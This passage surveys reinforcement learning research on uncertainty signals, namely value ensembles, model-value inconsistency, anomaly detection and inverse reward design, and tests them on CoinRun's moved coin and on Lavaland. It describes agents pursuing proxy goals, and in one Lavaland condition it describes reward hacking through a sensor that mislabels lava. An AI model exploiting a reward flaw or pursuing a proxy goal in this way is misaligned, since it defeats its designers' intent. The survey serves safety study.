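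The researchers trained five agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns both a policy and a value function. Averaging the agents did not significantly reduce falls. OATML suspects that averaging made behaviour incoherent, because the combined choice at one step may not fit the choice at the next. This matters little in a gridworld, where every move takes effect at once, but in CoinRun a jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent cannot change course in the air. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this inconsistency by following one head for a whole episode.

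The ensemble was more useful for predicting falls. For each state $s$, the researchers computed the mean $\mu(s)$ and the standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ of the five value estimates and combined them in a warning score:

$$U(s) = \alpha\,\mu(s) + \beta\,\sigma(s).$$

The designers choose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a high score to mean danger, $\alpha$ must be negative, because an agent that expects to fall expects little reward. Suppose the five estimates are 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 in one state and 9, 9, 9, 9 and −1 in another. Both means are 7, so a score based on the mean alone can't distinguish the two states. The standard deviations are about 0.6 and 4. With $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=1$, the scores are about −6.4 and −3, so the second state, where one member predicts a disaster, ranks as more dangerous.

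In this version of the game, a timeout carries the same penalty as a fall, so a low mean can indicate that the agent is stuck in a safe place rather than in danger of falling.

The designers turn the score into an alarm by calling for human help whenever $U$ exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more falls but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold. Its vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of dangerous moments that trigger the alarm, and its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of safe moments that do. A good score gives a curve that rises steeply towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

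A detector with a good ROC curve can still be a poor alarm if the danger is rare. Suppose a test contains 100,000 moments, 50 of them just before a fall. A threshold with a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent would produce 40 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

Kenton and his co-authors ran the agents once on each of 1,000 unseen levels and checked how well the score predicted a fall within the next step or within the next ten. With 10 training levels and a one-step window, adding the standard deviation clearly improved prediction over the mean alone. Prediction was harder overall with a ten-step window, and adding the standard deviation helped less. The benefit was also smaller with 25 training levels than with 10, and OATML's account of the work shows the same trend at 200 levels.

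The short window seriously limits the use the researchers had in mind. One step before the agent lands in lava, it is usually already in the air, and a human who took over then could not save it. A useful warning has to come before take-off, about five steps earlier, but the standard deviation's advantage shrinks as the window lengthens.

The effect of more training levels is harder to interpret. The ensemble members may have agreed more because they had learned to judge new levels correctly, which would have left fewer errors for disagreement to detect. They may also have come to share the errors that remained, and the later falls would then have been the kind an ensemble predicts worst. Comparing the ROC curves doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

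### Steering away from uncertain actions

An agent can also use the spread to choose actions without calling a human. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot planner that scores sequences of actions by their Q-values and subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's variance. The planner can then choose a plan with a slightly lower expected value if the ensemble's estimates for it vary less. Because the planner has to predict future states, the method is limited when the robot sees only part of the scene or events are highly random.

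*Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) gives an example of such a correction. One agent, the leader, puts down an object for another, the follower, to collect. In a warehouse scenario, the follower could not pick anything up from the central area, but its training had never included objects left there, and the value function greatly overestimated the return. A leader that relied on the value function alone dropped the object in the centre, while one that weighted the values by uncertainty chose the next-best area, where uncertainty was low.

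This is one illustrative case, but the reward was right and the uncertainty pointed to a real gap in the training data. The same weighting could also have steered the leader away from the centre if the object there had been easy to collect.

### Disagreement between a value function and a model

Training several agents is expensive. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a way to get several value estimates from one agent, provided it has learned both a value function $\hat v$ and a model of the environment. The agent can read the value of a state directly from $\hat v$. It can also use the model to predict the next $k$ steps, add up the predicted rewards, and apply $\hat v$ only to the state it predicts at the end:

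$$\hat v^{k}(s) = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat r_k + \gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s_k).$$

If the model and the value function were both exactly right, the Bellman equation would make all these estimates equal. Filos and his co-authors call the standard deviation of the estimates over different values of $k$ model-value inconsistency. A nonzero value indicates that at least one of the two is wrong. Suppose $\hat v$ gives a state the value 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the model predicts a reward of 1 and a next state worth 10, the one-step estimate is also 10, and the inconsistency is zero. If the model instead predicts a fall that gives a reward of −5 and ends the episode, the one-step estimate is −5, and the inconsistency is 7.5.

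The researchers tested the signal on five Procgen games, using predictions of up to five steps. Inconsistency was always low on the training levels and higher on unseen ones. As the number of training levels grew, inconsistency on unseen levels fell and test performance improved. An ordinary ensemble of five value heads showed a similar pattern in a single run. The researchers had added fixed random priors to the agent's value and reward predictions to make them differ in unvisited states, so these differences did not come from the model and value function alone.

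Their shift experiment used an empty 5 by 5 gridworld. The researchers collected 500 steps of data from an agent moving at random from the bottom right corner, removed every transition into or out of the top left cell, and learned a value function and a model from the rest. They then changed the environment so that it replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. A policy that always chose the action with the lowest inconsistency was still less likely than a random policy to enter the top left cell. The researchers concluded that avoiding inconsistency is robust to such a change.

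The reward in this gridworld was zero everywhere, so the top left cell was unfamiliar but not dangerous. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can use the signal to stay near familiar cells, even when its actions become less reliable. It does not test whether the signal distinguishes harmful new cells from harmless ones.

Agreement between the model and the value function also says little about whether the reward is right, since both learn from the recorded reward.

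### Disagreement that fades during long predictions

Looking further ahead would give an earlier warning, but only if the uncertainty stays informative throughout the prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this in latent dynamics models, which compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state will change. The tests used the recurrent state-space model, which the widely used Dreamer agents are built on, and covered four simulated control tasks with five training runs each.

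For every run, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next internal state. They picked starting states where the ensemble agreed most and others where it disagreed most, and had the model predict 50 steps ahead from each. Then they ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the real ones.

The error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but the disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low from familiar states, while from unfamiliar states it began high and quickly dropped to the same level. The researchers had selected the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, so some decline was likely anyway, but an accurate warning signal should have risen again as the error accumulated.

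Their explanation is that the predictions drift towards internal states that were common in training. Each step then looks familiar and the ensemble's members agree about it, even though the robot would actually be in a different state by then. The hospital robot would have the same problem if its predictions started in an occupied ward and drifted to an empty one within a few steps. The researchers compared this with an ensemble that predicted a simulated robot's body state directly. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, so the failure was at least visible. They describe the evidence for the drift as qualitative.

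The drift also led the model to systematically overestimate rewards in its long predictions, across 1,000 random starting states per run. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received fresh observations at every step. The familiar states it drifted towards appear to be ones where a trained agent does well, so an agent that plans with such a model could be both confident and too optimistic even though the reward function is correct.

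Berger and her co-authors list Filos and colleagues' work among studies that assume uncertainty in latent models reflects the reliability of long predictions. Berger's team did not test model-value inconsistency, and the Procgen results used predictions of only five steps. Those results may still be valid, but they don't show that the assumption holds for predictions ten times as long.

### What a fair positive result needs

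The CoinRun result depended on a correct penalty for lava. If there had been no penalty and the agents could have run straight through lava, the value estimates of all five could have agreed as closely there as on solid ground. The score might still have risen before a difficult jump or in an odd-looking level, but a supervisor would have had no reason to connect those alarms with lava.

The agents also had to encounter the danger in training. If lava had first appeared in the test, they might well have disagreed about it, but a new kind of treasure could have caused the same disagreement.

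Even with a correct reward and a familiar danger, the ensemble members may all miss the same new lava pit unless they extrapolate differently. The nine DQNs were trained independently, so each presumably had its own experience and starting weights. Filos et al. relied partly on random priors to make their members differ.

A fair test should also separate danger from novelty and show that the standard deviation adds information beyond the mean. The CoinRun test did both to some extent. Every test level was new, so an alarm that responded only to novelty would have gone off on safe and dangerous levels alike. The researchers also compared the full score with one that left out the standard deviation.

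## The moved coin in CoinRun

Like the lava, the coin in CoinRun has the correct reward, and agents see it in every training level. But if the coin is always in the same place, the training data cannot show whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for reaching that place.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues built this ambiguity into the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels they moved it to a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the wall. The reward function would have rewarded them for reaching the coin wherever it lay. The training lacked variety, as it did for the hospital robot that had only seen an empty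 ward.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often their agents would have picked up an invisible coin. The agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, but the difference may be small. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training seeds, making the coin invisible hardly changed the reward.

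Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin in some of the training levels too. Moving it in just 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced the failure further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, after which the agent could find coins anywhere. Other tasks need more variety, such as a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent relied on location until that region was quite large.

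*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior. It scored trained policies on both goals in these levels. Policies that did badly on the intended goal still did well on the proxy, although the proxy was not used in their training.

Uncertainty about the coin is epistemic, but training on more ordinary levels would not reduce it. A Bayesian learner that began with even odds on "coin" and "right end" would still have even odds after 100,000 ordinary levels, since both explanations predict every reward equally well. It would value touching a coin in the middle of a level at 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. That spread would be an excellent warning, but a trained network may not retain any of this uncertainty.

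### What the value function responds to

Langosco and colleagues recorded the estimates of PPO's value function, called the critic, for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also computed which pixels most affected the estimate. The coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally stood out, but the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

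They then let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, but the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "get to the wall".

This mismatch limits what a value ensemble could reveal about a PPO agent. Several critics might assign the wall similar or different values while the policy takes the agent somewhere else. DQN doesn't have this problem because it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

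### Asking an expert for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether signs of uncertainty could make such an agent call for help in time. They trained one PPO agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. They then generated moved-coin levels from 1,000 random seeds and ran the first agent on them without retraining it. At any step, the agent could ask for help, and the expert would choose the action for that step.

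The researchers first tried five signals from the agent's action probabilities. Four were the probability and the logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) of the most likely action, and the same two quantities for the action the agent chose. The fifth was entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. They set thresholds for each signal using its values on the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of its training values. They did not set a penalty for asking, since that depends on the application, and instead compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

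With any of the five signals, the agent performed better than it did without help, and no signal was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked for help mostly at the right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. When it reached the wall, the level did not end, which had never happened in training.

The thresholds also show that, overall, the agent was about as sure of its actions in the levels with the moved coin as in the familiar ones. With the threshold set at the 20th percentile in training, the agent asked at about 20 per cent of test steps, and other percentiles gave similar matches.

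Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, a method for detecting unusual inputs. It trains a network $\phi$ to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere around a centre $c$, and scores a new observation $x$ by its distance from that centre:

$$A(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert.$$

They trained one detector on the raw screen images and another on the agent's internal features, taken from the second-to-last layer of its policy network. The detector using internal features clearly beat the action signals, while the one using raw images barely did, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

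An agent that asked the expert for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than agents using any of the five action signals and about as well as those using the anomaly scores. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so many of them come while the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. The detector that used internal features also asked throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the action signals may therefore have come from asking earlier rather than from detecting the misplaced coin.

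To see how much room for improvement remained, the researchers trained two help policies directly on the test levels. At each step, these policies decided only whether the agent or the expert should act. A deployed system could not normally be trained this way, so the results are an upper bound. Both policies did far better than every other method, and better even than the expert acting alone.

| Input to the help policy | Asked with the coin in view | Asked without the coin in view |
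|---|---|---|
| Raw screen images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that used the images queried the expert only when the coin was in view. The policy that used the agent's features queried more than twice as often when the coin was out of view. It tended to query near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the coins were on ledges, so this worked well without any information about the coin.

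Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If so, no warning computed from those features alone could respond to it. However, the evidence is indirect. Asking for help near ledges may have worked so well that the help policy did not have to use the coin, even if the features contained some information about it. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the coin did occasionally affect the critic's estimate. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is in view.

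### What a value ensemble would probably do

Trinh and colleagues used a single agent, and none of their signals measured disagreement across an ensemble of separately trained value functions.

As a possible remedy, Shah and colleagues proposed in 2022 using an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network to keep many functions that all fit the training data, and deferring to a human wherever the functions disagree. They warned that an agent that acts only on unanimous agreement may be too cautious, and that Bayesian averaging depends heavily on the prior. The proposal also relies on the ensemble members learning different goals.

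A small model shows why they might not. Let $c = 1$ when the agent touches the coin and $e = 1$ when the agent is at the right end. Each member predicts the reward as $w_c c + w_e e$. In training, $c$ and $e$ are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, which training moves to 10. Both weights receive the same gradient, so the difference between them keeps its initial value.

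If the designers draw the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, each member ends up with a $w_c$ of 5, give or take 0.07. The members therefore agree almost perfectly that a coin in mid-level is worth 5. The Bayesian learner with even odds arrived at the same average but with a standard deviation of 5, so the ensemble captures almost none of that learner's uncertainty.

In a deep network, one feature is usually easier to learn than the other. The wall is large and the coin is small, so every member may rely on the wall and value the coin at 0. The standard deviation of their values for a coin in mid-level is then 0, as it would be if every member had learned the value of 10 that the designers intended. A warning appears only if the members differ. If one of five values the coin at 10 and the others at 0, the standard deviation is 4.

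*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) provides the closest evidence on how often separately trained agents learn different goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes. Within each experiment they varied only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training levels. In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Most strongly preferred the gem, so an ensemble drawn from them would usually have agreed.

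When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the green line, while others still chose the yellow gem. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel went for the green line, while those that had used the red channel went for the gem. The training was the same in both tests, so the objects in the test determined whether an ensemble would have given a warning.

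Some differences between agents were very rare. The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one was highly capable yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An ensemble of five agents picked at random would include that one about 1 per cent of the time.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason to expect ensemble members to agree. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape tended to influence these preferences more than colour, and goals from the first training stage often persisted after the second. A model with a few variables could predict an agent's preferences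 well from its training history alone. Ensemble members usually share a training history, so they would probably share many preferences. But Brown and Young trained one agent for each history, so their results do not show how much preferences vary between seeds.

Langosco and colleagues report that CoinRun agents consistently ran past the coin across training seeds. The members of a value ensemble trained on the standard levels would therefore most likely agree with each other and all miss the coin. No direct test of this appears to have been published. The CoinRun ensemble that predicted falls into lava was not tested with moved coins.

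The right wall is a likely place for such an ensemble to disagree, if it disagrees at all. Training levels ended when the agent reached the coin, so the members have no data on standing at the wall with no coin there. A warning at that point would come as late as the requests for help in Trinh and colleagues' experiment.

A late warning can still be useful if the system continues to record rewards after training. The critic predicts a reward of nearly 10 at the wall, but the agent receives nothing. Because the recorded reward is correct, comparing it with the prediction would expose the mistake after one level.

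### Learning several reward hypotheses on purpose

Designers don't have to leave the differences between ensemble members to chance. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains a set of classifiers to agree on labelled training data and to disagree on unlabelled new data. In outline, the training minimizes

$$\text{error on training data} + \lambda \times \text{agreement on new data},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement counts. In the small model of the coin, two members with weights of 5 and 5 fit the training levels perfectly. So do two members with weights of 10 and 0 and of 0 and 10, one for the coin and one for the right end. On new images of a coin away from the wall, the members of the second pair differ by 10, so the second term favours that pair.

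Ordinary ensembles have no such term. *DIVE* (2024), which applies a related idea to graph-structured data, cites earlier findings that ordinary ensembles do not counteract simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used this kind of diversity to address the moved-coin problem in *CoinRun*. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), starts with an agent trained on ordinary levels and a separate set of rewarded and unrewarded examples. Each example contains two successive screen images and a code for the action taken. The agent then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saves images from the first 50 steps. It receives no reward information while doing so.

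ACE compared the new images with the training examples and produced two candidate reward functions, one that gave a high score for reaching the right end and one that gave a high score for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For a second agent, a person could provide one bit of information by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each function and picking the right function. This agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, with the chosen function as its reward.

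The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels. For comparison, they included a simple rule that switched at random between ways of moving right.

| Agent | Information beyond the ordinary training levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Unlabelled images from moved-coin levels | 65.42% |
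| ACE agent | The same images and one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than the simple rule, possibly because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The ACE agent got it 16.20 points more often than the rule. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin behind it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall. These results suggest that ACE changed the agent's goal.

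The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, although the paper's full title describes goal misgeneralization in CoinRun as solved. The researchers did not compare this agent with one trained on the true reward in the same levels for the same number of steps, so it is unclear how many of the misses came from an imperfect reward function and how many from too little training. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also practised in moved-coin levels, so some of its gain may come from practice.

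ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm derives the two reward functions, so other researchers would need ACE or an open equivalent to check the result. Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman worked at Aligned AI Limited, which gave them a commercial interest in a good result.

The method needs the unlabelled images because they show coins away from the wall, the combination missing from training. Without them, the candidate functions could just as easily differ over the background or the monsters. Designers using the method therefore have to collect data from the new setting before they rely on the agent there. Trinh and colleagues' action signals and anomaly scores used no data from the test levels, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

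A natural next step, which Armstrong and colleagues did not take, would be to use the difference between the two functions as an alarm. The functions should diverge as soon as the agent is about to touch a coin in mid-level, early enough for it to stop and ask. In a richer environment, many more features would coincide with the reward, and a method that kept a candidate for each of them could raise the alarm almost constantly, which is the excessive caution that Shah and colleagues warned about.

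### Asking for help in other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier work on asking for help to 19 environments, in a benchmark later published as *YRC-Bench* (for "yield and request control"). Three of the environments are gridworlds, 11 are Procgen games and five are tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each one, a novice that has mastered the training tasks faces different test tasks with an expert available. At every step, the help policy must decide whether the novice or the expert acts, without having encountered the expert or the test tasks before.

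The score subtracts a cost for each step on which the expert acts:

$$r_t = R(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\,\bar R.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step, and the penalty applies only when the policy calls the expert. At $\alpha = 1$, always calling the expert earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues combined the results for several values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 into one score.

None of the 23 methods they compared came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned in simulation, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

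Signals from the novice's action probabilities and logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD had done better in Trinh and colleagues' moved-coin test. The results may differ because the two tests changed the environments in different ways. In the benchmark's version of CoinRun, the test levels are harder than the training levels, but the coin stays at the right end. A novice that can't make a difficult jump may well be unsure what to do, while an agent with the wrong goal can be sure of every step. Danesh and colleagues also used Deep SVDD with its default settings, so tuning might have improved its results.

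Replacing the candidate policies with help policies trained directly on the test tasks brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 of the 19, such policies did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. This fits the result for the moved coin. Danesh and colleagues suggest that a novice trained only to work alone does not acquire uncertainty information that a help policy can easily use. None of their 23 methods measured disagreement between value functions.

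In three environments, simple methods performed nearly as well as the policies trained on the test tasks. One was a gridworld where the agent has to get through a gap in a wall of lava. The novice had already learned about lava, and the test only made the grid larger.

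## Uncertainty about the designer's intended reward in Lavaland

In the lava and coin experiments so far, the reward function was right but the training was too narrow. A designer can also forget about lava, so that the reward function has no penalty for it and the robot first encounters it after deployment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by making the robot uncertain about the reward function itself.

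In the Lavaland example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she tests it on maps that contain only grass and dirt. A robot that takes her reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But a reward function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on every map Alice tested, so the robot has no grounds for preferring the one she wrote. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and only for the environments Alice had in mind.

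### From the written reward to the intended one

Let $\xi$ be a path through the map and $\phi(\xi)$ a list of feature counts, such as the number of grass cells on the path. The reward for a path has the linear form introduced earlier, $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Alice writes the proxy weights $\tilde w$, the weights she really wants are $w^*$, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The observation model gives the probability that she writes $\tilde w$:

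$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)$ is the probability that a robot trained on $\tilde w$ takes path $\xi$. The expectation is the average true reward Alice gets in training if she writes $\tilde w$, so she is more likely to write weights that work well there. The parameter $\beta$ represents her skill. At $\beta=0$ she picks weights at random, and with a large $\beta$ she almost always picks the best ones available.

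Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate $w$ is what she wants:

$$P(w^*=w \mid \tilde w,\tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_{w'})\,dw'.$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature counts of a robot trained on $\tilde w$, and $\phi_{w'}$ is the average feature counts of a robot trained on any other weights $w'$ that Alice could have written. A candidate $w$ gains probability if the behaviour produced by Alice's weights scores higher under $w$ than the behaviour the alternatives would have produced.

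If training contains no lava, the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every $\phi_{w'}$, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior.

### An example with three weights

Suppose the robot's prior fixes the reward at 10 for reaching the target and −0.5 for each step. Grass is worth −1 or 1 per cell, lava is worth −20, 0 or 20, and the prior treats all six combinations as equally likely. Alice writes −1 for grass and 0 for lava. Her training map has two equally long routes to the target, one across three grass cells and one over dirt only.

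With $\beta=1$, Alice would write the negative weight with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95 per cent, if she dislikes grass, and 5 per cent if she likes it. The robot therefore assigns a probability of 95 per cent to her disliking grass. Each lava weight still has a probability of one third, and the standard deviation is still about 16. A thousand more maps of this kind would settle whether she likes grass but leave the standard deviation unchanged.

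In use, the robot finds a direct route of four steps, one of them over lava, and a detour of eight steps over dirt.

| Reward function | Value of direct route | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's written reward | 8 | 6 |
| Candidate with lava at −20 | −12 | 6 |
| Candidate with lava at 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Candidate with lava at 20 | 28 | 6 |
| Mean of the candidates | 8 | 6 |
| Worst case | −12 | 6 |

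A robot that maximizes mean reward crosses the lava because the good and bad possibilities cancel, while one that maximizes worst-case reward takes the detour.

If an ensemble like those in earlier sections were trained on Alice's written reward, its members' value estimates for lava might differ at first, but crossing the lava would remove the differences, as opening the chest did for the miscounted bomb in Deep Sea. In inverse reward design, the value of the direct route has a standard deviation of 16 because the candidate rewards assign different values to lava. Recording rewards from more crossings would not reduce this uncertainty, since the robot already has Alice's written reward.

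### Planning for the worst case

In the experiments, the robot draws a sample of weight vectors $w_1, w_2, \dots$ from the posterior and picks the path

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s\in\xi} \min_i\, w_i^{\top}\phi(s).$$

The robot takes the worst case separately at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried taking it once for the whole path, which was much less robust. Suppose the map contains ice as well as lava, and the sample has only two vectors, one with lava at −20 and ice at 20 and the other with the values reversed. A path that crosses one lava cell and one ice cell scores 0 under both vectors, so the whole-path version doesn't reveal the danger, whereas the step-by-step version scores each cell −20, for a total of −40.

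Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to all the features can change a cautious robot's choice, although it doesn't affect a robot that maximizes the mean reward. With the starting state as the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary comparison, using the average feature counts from training as the reference worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

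### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a gridworld with dirt, grass and targets. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps added lava, which covered 5 per cent of them. The researchers compared a robot that followed the written reward literally with robots that used a posterior over the designer's intended reward and planned for the worst case. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

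In two conditions, the robot received ready-made terrain indicators. In one, lava had its own indicator, which was always zero in training. The other tested reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function. The robot had two sensors that agreed on all the training terrain, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as a target. The robot could not tell from the training data which sensor Alice cared about, so the cautious robot went to the target on which both agreed.

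The other two conditions had no lava indicator. Each cell had 50 raw measurements, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain type. In one condition, Alice fitted a linear reward directly to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target. In the other, she trained a classifier for those three types and applied her reward weights to its output. The reward for a lava cell was arbitrary in both conditions.

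Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the crossing rates only as a bar chart. With ready-made indicators, the robots that used the posterior reliably avoided the lava, while the literal robot drove into it far more often. The pattern was essentially the same with the raw measurements. A robot using the posterior could avoid lava without an indicator because some weightings of the 50 measurements penalized lava and fitted Alice's choice as well as her own weights did.

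All the robots did worse with the classifier. It had to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, so at least one lava cell on the map was fairly likely to look like a target. The posterior also became less reliable because the classifier transformed the measurements before the inference began. Even the successful conditions depended on features that could distinguish lava from safe ground, and a robot's reward model may lack such features.

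### What the caution costs

Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly requires planning a path for every reward function Alice could have written. The Lavaland robots used two approximations. One summed over a random sample of reward functions. The other summed over paths, as if Alice had given $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces, which turns the calculation into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from demonstrations.

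*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs less computation. It learns a distribution over the optimal Q-values and computes rewards from them with the Bellman equation, so it does not have to plan again for each candidate reward. The method learned from demonstrations in two Atari games using only the screen images.

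They also tested caution in a gridworld with a single unknown tile, where one expert demonstration was consistent with both crossing the tile and going around it. A robot that maximized the mean crossed the tile, because it valued crossing at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and it took the detour.

The robot would also avoid unfamiliar cells that are harmless. If the unfamiliar cell in the example were a pot of gold worth 20, the robot would have the same prior and take the same detour, giving up 22 points. Bajgar and colleagues measured a similar effect on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, where the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. They scaled returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the best policy under the true reward scored 100. Under the posterior, that best policy averaged 64 and scored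 −4 in its worst tenth of cases, because it was not optimized to avoid cells whose reward the demonstrations left uncertain.

Planning for the worst tenth didn't always pay off either.

| Posterior and plan | Average return under the posterior | Return in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reference sampler, plan for the mean | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Reference sampler, cautious plan | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Bajgar and colleagues' method, plan for the mean | 106.4 | 49.0 |
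| Bajgar and colleagues' method, cautious plan | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the fast approximation, caution lowered the average by about 17 points and improved the worst tenth by less than one point, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that their method approximates the extremes of the posterior less well than its mean.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) lets the designer adjust how cautious the system is by setting the acceptable risk. The method measures uncertainty about each terrain's weight from 0 to 1, then compares routes by both risk and length, since longer routes use more energy and time.

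The prior matters a great deal because the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. If the three candidate weights for lava were −1, 0 and 1, the worst case for the direct route would be 7, and even the cautious robot would cross the lava. A reviewer for the NIPS conference (2017) asked what designers should do about the prior and acknowledged that no answer would be universal. The hospital robot's ensemble had the same problem, because its warning depended on how widely the designers had spread its starting weights.

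The robot also needs a correct assumption about which environments Alice considered. Suppose it wrongly assumes that she tested her reward on the map with the lava shortcut. Someone who hated lava would be unlikely to write a reward that sends robots through it, so the probability of the −20 candidate would fall from one third to about one in 60 million, and the robot would confidently cross the lava.

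### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed a way to choose those questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice wants a cheap flight but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Her reward function covers price and layovers, and it leads to the right flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she forgot overnight flights. The program then offers her two reward functions, one that leads to a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that leads to an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the daytime flight shows that she prefers not to fly overnight.

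The program picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

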